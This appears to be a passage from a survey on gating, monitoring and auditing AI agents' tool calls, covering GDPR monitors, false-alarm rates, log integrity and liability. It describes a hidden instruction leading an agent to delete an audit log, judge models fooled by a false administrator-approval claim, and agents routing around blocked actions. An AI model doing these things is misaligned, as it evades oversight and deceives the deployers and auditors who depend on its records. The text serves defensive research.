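In Schneider's theory, a gate that blocks every action enforces every safety property, because forbidding more runs never breaks one. A useful gate also has to let legitimate work through, and test results should cover both how well it stops violations and how well it allows that work.

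*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that works with 14 frameworks for building agents. The gate extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments, including deeply nested text, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of known attacks. It then applies the company's own rules and allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and a hidden instruction leads the agent to write a database query that would also delete the audit log. The gate finds the deletion in the text of the query.

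The gate blocked all 48 attacks in the test and delayed each call by a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Since a language model typically takes at least a second to respond, users wouldn't notice the delay. Yuan and colleagues selected the attacks from documented techniques of the kinds that the patterns cover, which makes the detection result less impressive, and they acknowledge that the gate may miss new variants. It also can't stop a call that bypasses the software it is attached to.

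The gate wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. That rate is low for a single call, but an agent may make hundreds of calls in one task. If each call independently has a 1.2% chance of a false alarm, the gate would stop about 91% of 200-call tasks at least once (1 − 0.988^200), and about 21% of 20-call tasks. To stop only one in ten of the 200-call tasks, the gate could wrongly flag no more than about one call in 1,900.

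The false alarms weren't independent, though. All six came from legitimate database queries that combined conditions with the word OR, which also appears in a common type of attack. The more often an agent writes such queries, the more often it would be interrupted, and one that writes them constantly might hardly finish any tasks. Yuan and colleagues suggest exempting the tools concerned. This would remove the false alarms, but it could also let through the attacks the pattern was meant to catch.

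A false alarm does little harm if the agent can rephrase its query and carry on. If the gate sends the call to a person instead, the false alarm adds work for reviewers who may already have too many requests to read properly.

Ray measured how blocking calls affects an agent's work. In these tests, a small language model judged each proposed call while attackers tried to mislead the agent through the data it read.

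| | No gate | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | None | 12% | 78% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The lighter gate's effect on attacks could have been due to chance. The stricter gate clearly worked, but only by refusing most of what the agent tried to do. Both the agent and the judges were small models, so a better judge could probably protect as well with fewer refusals.

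Ray also found that a refusal can change what the agent does next. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but another five succeeded only with the gate in place. A company therefore can't predict how well a gate will work just by applying it to recordings of an agent that ran without one.

### A monitor for data protection rules

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, applied path-dependent rules to the GDPR. Their monitor labels each message and tool call with the types of personal data it contains and the purpose it serves. It then checks four rules:

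- The agent uses data for a purpose that requires consent only after the person has given it.
- The agent uses data only for purposes that the company has declared.
- Each tool call contains only the types of data that its purpose requires.
- After a person has asked the company to erase their data, the agent doesn't disclose it again.

In one example, a customer tells a shopping assistant, "I already consented to marketing yesterday." The agent treats this as consent and tries to send a marketing email. The monitor blocks the email because only the company's opt-in system can create a record of consent. If the violation is that a call includes unnecessary data, the monitor can remove that data and let the rest of the call go ahead.

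Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor on four agents, which handled shopping, airline bookings, medical records and new bank customers. They instructed the agents not to refuse requests, so that the model's own refusals would not improve the monitor's results. They compared the monitor with Presidio, a Microsoft program that detects personal data in individual messages. In the shopping and banking cases, Presidio let through at least 98% of the attacks that got around the consent rule. It could recognise an email address but kept no record of whether the customer had agreed to marketing.

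When its labels were correct, the monitor stopped every violation and raised no false alarms. This mainly confirms that the rules work as Kahani and colleagues intended, since the monitor is designed to catch every violation when the labels are correct. When the monitor missed each type of data 10% of the time, up to 12% of violations got through. When it added wrong labels at the same rate, it flagged up to 16% of harmless conversations. Kahani and colleagues conclude that the monitor's reliability depends more on the labels than on the rules.

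Purpose labels have a different weakness, because they come mainly from a table that someone writes in advance. For the council's scheduling assistant, that table might list the project plan and email tools under "arranging meetings". The monitor could have blocked the email about Marta's surgery, since arranging a meeting doesn't require health data. But the call that gave her projects to a colleague contained only names and project titles. It would have carried the label "arranging meetings" and passed, even though the agent had used a sick note to decide who does which job.

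Kahani and colleagues leave impact assessments and breach notification out of the monitor's scope because these are duties of the organisation, not events in a conversation. Schneider's result suggests that no improvement to the monitor would let it cover breach notification.

### Who writes the rules

A gate's rules are also written in advance, but they can cover actions that nobody foresaw. A rule against sending confidential data outside the company doesn't mention any particular tool, so it could apply to a script the agent wrote a minute ago, as long as the gate can detect that the script does this.

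The company no longer has to list what the agent will do, but it still has to list the kinds of event that count as sending. Schneider warns that a rule about sending works only if its author has identified every way to send, including ones "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. An agent could send data by uploading a file to a website, putting customers' names in a search query or saving a document in a folder that a supplier can open.

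Kaptein and colleagues suggest that compliance officers start from templates. An officer might choose a template that requires approval before certain actions, then fill in the types of action and the agents it applies to. This takes knowledge of the business but no programming. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces rules already written in the instructions that accompany an agent's skills, such as a requirement to complete one check before taking an action. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) can base a decision on which message led to an action and which approvals came before it. A company could use this to treat a request from a manager differently from the same words in a stranger's email.

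New rules need testing because a rule that looks reasonable may block ordinary work or interact badly with other rules. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running each rule for a while in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. This would reveal many false alarms, but not how the agent responds to a refusal, which Ray's results suggest can matter.

Some rule sets are also too complex to analyse. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no general method can determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. Simpler rules, such as a daily spending cap for each recipient or a ban on sending after a user withdraws permission, don't have this problem.

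No set of rules will cover every action the gate has to check. If the gate allows the uncovered actions, it protects only against dangers that someone anticipated. If it refuses them, it works like an allowlist, and the agent has to wait for someone to write a new rule. Errico proposes holding only the unclear cases, a compromise that works if the gate can identify them and the company can resolve them quickly.

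A language model could decide these cases faster than a person, but attackers can mislead it just as they mislead the agent. Ray tested eleven models as judges by adding to their input a short, false statement that an administrator had approved the request. For eight of them, the share of attacks missed rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points. A fixed rule that requires a record from the company's approval system would not be affected by such a statement.

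Refusing by default makes the most sense for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Where regulation requires the gate's guarantees, Kaptein and colleagues would also have it refuse every action if it breaks down. Errico's specification forbids any mode that lets actions through unchecked. Both positions depend on stopping being safe, but stopping an agent halfway through a job can be dangerous. For jobs where it would be, the company would need a rule requiring the agent to get permission for all the steps before it takes the first.

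## Audit after the action

A gate can apply only the rules it has, so an agent will sometimes take a harmful action that no rule covers. An audit comes too late to prevent the first leak or deletion, but it doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do.

### What an auditor needs to know

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email or that a person approved the second one. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent an ordinary email or got around the check.

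Nian and colleagues list five questions that an audit must answer. In the quarterly-report example, an auditor investigating the email at the end of Run B would need the following evidence.

| Question | What the record has to contain |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The email's recipients, text and attachments, and the customer data the agent had read |
| In what context? | Every step of the run, including failed attempts, refusals and approvals |
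| Did it break a rule? | The sensitivity of the data, the members of the mailing list and the rule in force that day |
| Who was responsible? | The employee who set the task, the agent's permissions, and any sub-agents or outside tools it used |
| Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

One field missing from a log can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a company forbids email to outsiders without the finance director's approval. If its log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether any of 10,000 emails complied. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) therefore recommends recording every step in order, including what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked and which person it consulted.

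A complete record also creates a privacy risk. The log of the council's scheduling assistant would contain Marta's sick note, so the council would have to restrict who could read the log and decide how long to keep it.

### What the law already requires

Several of the regimes already require records or a later review, but their authors did not have agents in mind.

| Regime | What it requires | What is unclear for agents |
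|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must automatically log events that help identify risks and substantial modifications | Whether the log must include every tool call and its arguments |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life | How a provider can get this data from an agent inside a customer's business |
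| US export controls | Exporters must keep records of their exports, generally for five years | How to keep a record of an export that nobody recognised as one |
| IT change management | Staff must review an emergency change afterwards | Who starts the review if an agent makes the change and nobody declares an emergency |

Under the AI Act, providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the technical details depend on European standards. Nannini and colleagues report that the main draft standard on logging was still a confidential working document in early 2026.

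In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) argues that no regulation requires logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did over many steps and who was responsible. The criticism is fair for most agents, which aren't high-risk under the EU AI Act. But Chu goes too far in stating that the Act doesn't require logging of agents' actions, because a high-risk recruitment agent would have to log at least the events relevant to its risks.

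Export law also gives companies a reason to audit themselves. Suppose the aerospace firm reviews its agent's log in March and finds that the agent uploaded the bracket drawing to the cloud service in January. The firm can then disclose the violation to the State Department, provided the log identifies both the file and the service. Disclosure won't retrieve the drawing, but the department can treat it as a reason for a lighter penalty.

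### A benchmark result with no source

Chu's survey credits "Garcia et al." with a benchmark of agents' logs in which every tested framework lost at least 30% of the "causal audit evidence" in normal operation. The reference instead leads to *Agent Audit* by Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), which describes a program that scans an agent's code and settings for security flaws before deployment. In a test on 22 samples with 42 known flaws, the program found 40 and raised six false alarms. The test did not measure how much evidence any log lost.

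The same paragraph of the survey names the wrong authors for two more references and wrongly describes the 2025 AI Agent Index, a catalogue of 30 products, as a benchmark of companies' governance. No published benchmark appears to match the description of the 30% result, so the figure should not count as evidence.

### How reliable agents' records are

Better evidence comes from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 16 agent frameworks to see whether an outsider could check an agent's record without trusting the harness that wrote it. None allowed this. Thirteen had nothing suitable, and the other three had only a log that the framework itself wrote. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a second model from another company also found no framework that qualified.

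A common way to protect a log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The chain reveals later changes to an entry, but not whether the entry was true when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and record a made-up sentence in another 14. All 28 false records passed the hash chain's verification.

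Records can also mislead without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent three together, the harness rejected them and prompted the model to send one, but it recorded neither the model's reply nor the rejection. The rejected calls never ran, but an auditor may need to know about them, as with the blocked email described by Nian and colleagues. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

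Records are still useful for finding out what went wrong. Three AI models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs with the record, but in 17% or less with only the final code. The models were much worse at noticing that a record was false. Dai and colleagues carefully altered one item in each of 115 records and mixed the altered copies with the originals.

| Reader | Altered records it flagged | Originals it wrongly flagged |
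|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

A second record, written outside the harness, worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the messages between the harness and the model and the harness's actions on its environment, then had a program compare this log with the harness's own record. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the program detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. The AI readers did not identify faults more often when given the second log.

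These were programming tasks in an environment that the researchers controlled. A company could make similar comparisons using its email server's log and the model provider's copy of each request, but if the agent used ten outside services, the company might need records from all ten. Matching records would also show only that the agent took an action, not that it had permission.

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) examined how much an investigator could learn from the log formats of six agent platforms and protocols. It looked for seven kinds of information about a decision, such as its authorisation, the policy behind it and the agent's reasoning. The formats scored between 42.9% and 85.7% for completeness, which corresponds to three to six of the seven. Most formats lacked the agent's reasoning. That may be the least serious gap, because a model's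 stated reasons are weak evidence of why it acted, whereas an auditor can't assign responsibility without knowing who authorised the action.

Solozobov used one worked example per format and one annotator, so the scores may not match those of real logs. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that even when agent frameworks use the same format, they differ in which information they record, change or leave out.

Customers may not get even these logs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions, and six showed only summaries of their reasoning. Twelve offered no way to monitor usage, or only warned users who had reached a usage limit. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 entries about safety. Some developers may keep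 better records than they advertise, but a customer choosing an agent can't rely on that.

### When the threat of liability works

An audit encourages a deployer to be careful only if the deployer expects to bear the cost of what the audit finds. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making people pay for harm afterwards with regulating their conduct beforehand. Liability works best when those who cause harm understand the risk, can pay for the damage and are likely to be sued. The choice between the two approaches also depends on their administrative costs.

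In the model in *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a company spends *x* on precautions, and an accident that causes harm *h* then has probability *p*(*x*). The best level of precaution minimises the total cost, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A company that always pays for the harm bears this whole cost, so it has a reason to choose that level.

Suppose a leak by a company's agent would cause customers $100,000 of harm, and a gate that costs $20,000 a year would cut the annual chance of a leak from 50% to 10%. The gate would reduce expected harm by $40,000 a year, so a company that had to pay for every leak would buy it. If customers could trace only one leak in four to the company, the gate would save the company $10,000 a year in expected payments, and the company wouldn't buy it.

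Shavell proposes dividing the damages for hard-to-trace harm by the probability of having to pay them. Here they would rise to $400,000, and the company would again have a reason to buy the gate. But if the company had only $40,000, higher damages would make no difference, because it couldn't pay them. The gate would then save it at most $16,000 a year, even if customers traced every leak.

Deployers of agents meet Shavell's conditions to different degrees. A deployer usually knows its own data and customers better than a regulator does, but may know little about how the agent's model behaves in unusual situations. The model's provider may know more about this, and can change the model after the deployer has tested it.

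Deployers differ in how much they can pay. Amazon could compensate customers for almost any outage, but a small company might not be able to cover the losses from one deleted database. Insurance helps, but it can weaken the incentive to be careful. Shavell points out that this problem disappears if the insurer can observe the company's precautions and set the premium accordingly. A reliable log of an agent's actions and refusals could help an insurer do this. Shavell also suggests extending liability to a party with some control over the injurer, which here might be the agent's provider.

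It is easy to find the company behind an email sent from its own account, but an agent's activity on the web can be harder to trace. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented policy of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. Only seven published stable technical identifiers, and six presented themselves to websites much like an ordinary person using Chrome. ChatGPT Agent went further than the others by signing each web request, but the signature identifies only the product, so a website would need OpenAI's help to find the customer.

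The victim also has to notice the harm and think it worth suing over. Even if Marta learned why her projects had moved, suing might cost her more than she could recover. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs at least a dollar to run for every dollar that victims receive.

Shavell concluded that liability is appropriate for the typical accident, but that serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation. By the same reasoning, a company could rely mainly on audits to catch wrongly scheduled meetings, but not to catch transfers of missile designs, which could cause far more harm than the company could pay for.

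### Harm that someone can undo and harm that nobody can

If an agent wrongly rewrites a price list and the company keeps every version of the file, an employee who finds the mistake can restore the old list in seconds. But a disclosure of personal data can't be fully undone. Once the outside accountant has read the customer records in Run B, the company can ask them to delete the email, but it can't make them forget the contents or be certain that no copy remains. The audit still helps the company work out which customers to warn and what to tell the data protection authority.

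*GoEX* (Patil et al., 2024) proposes a system in which a user examines the effects of an action after it runs and reverses any that are unwanted, instead of checking every action beforehand. Checking the result can be easier than reading the code that will produce it. The system also limits the damage an action can do by restricting what it can affect, which matters most when the action cannot be reliably undone.

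To undo an action, software needs either a copy of the earlier state or an action that reverses it, such as deleting a calendar entry that the agent created. Undoing a whole run generally means reversing its steps from last to first. This is difficult if someone else has since edited the same file, because restoring the old version would erase their work too. The software also can't reverse an action that is missing from the record.

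In later designs, PostgresAI's rehearsals use a copy of the database that the company can discard, while Bhadane and colleagues' controller arranges a further action to compensate for a mistaken one. After a mistaken insurance payment, that might mean asking for the money back, but the claimant may already have spent it.

A company can also make some actions reversible by delaying their final effect. It could hold email to outside recipients for ten minutes, or keep deleted storage volumes for 30 days before erasing them, which would have prevented much of PocketOS's data loss. The delay only helps if someone finds the mistake before it ends. A monthly audit could catch most wrongly deleted volumes in time, but almost none of the emails.

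### Using an audit to improve the next list

An audit can find actions that nobody thought to list. Suppose the company reviews 500 runs of its quarterly-report agent. In 40 of them the agent wrote a script to merge sales and cost figures, and in three it emailed the mailing list that includes the accountant. The scripts were harmless and nearly identical, so the company turns one into a tested tool and adds it to the allowlist. It also adds a gate rule that checks a mailing list's members before any email goes out. Change managers do something similar when they turn a fix that has worked many times into a standard change.

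Audits can also check rules that a gate can't enforce because they depend on comparisons between runs. An auditor with the results of 1,000 job applications can compare the recruitment agent's shortlisting rates for different ethnic groups, if the company may lawfully use data on applicants' ethnicity.

Rare problems are hard to find by reading a sample. If one run in 1,000 contains a violation, an auditor who reads 200 randomly chosen runs has about an 18% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.999^200). Software can search every run for known violations, but an unlisted action may not match any known pattern. Software can also flag runs with a tool, recipient or sequence of actions that has never appeared before, and a person can read those first.

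An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that too little information in the record can produce the same low score as a poor method of analysis. To tell which problem it has, a company could plant known violations in test runs and, if its auditors miss some, check whether the log contained the necessary evidence. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) uses a related method, removing one kind of information at a time, such as identity or the source of data, and measuring which faults an investigator can still diagnose.

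The company also has to repeat the audit after changing its rules, because the agent might take one of the unexpected detours that Kaptein and colleagues warn about. If the company blocks email to the mailing list, the agent might save the report in a shared folder that the accountant can open, and the next audit would have to include that folder.
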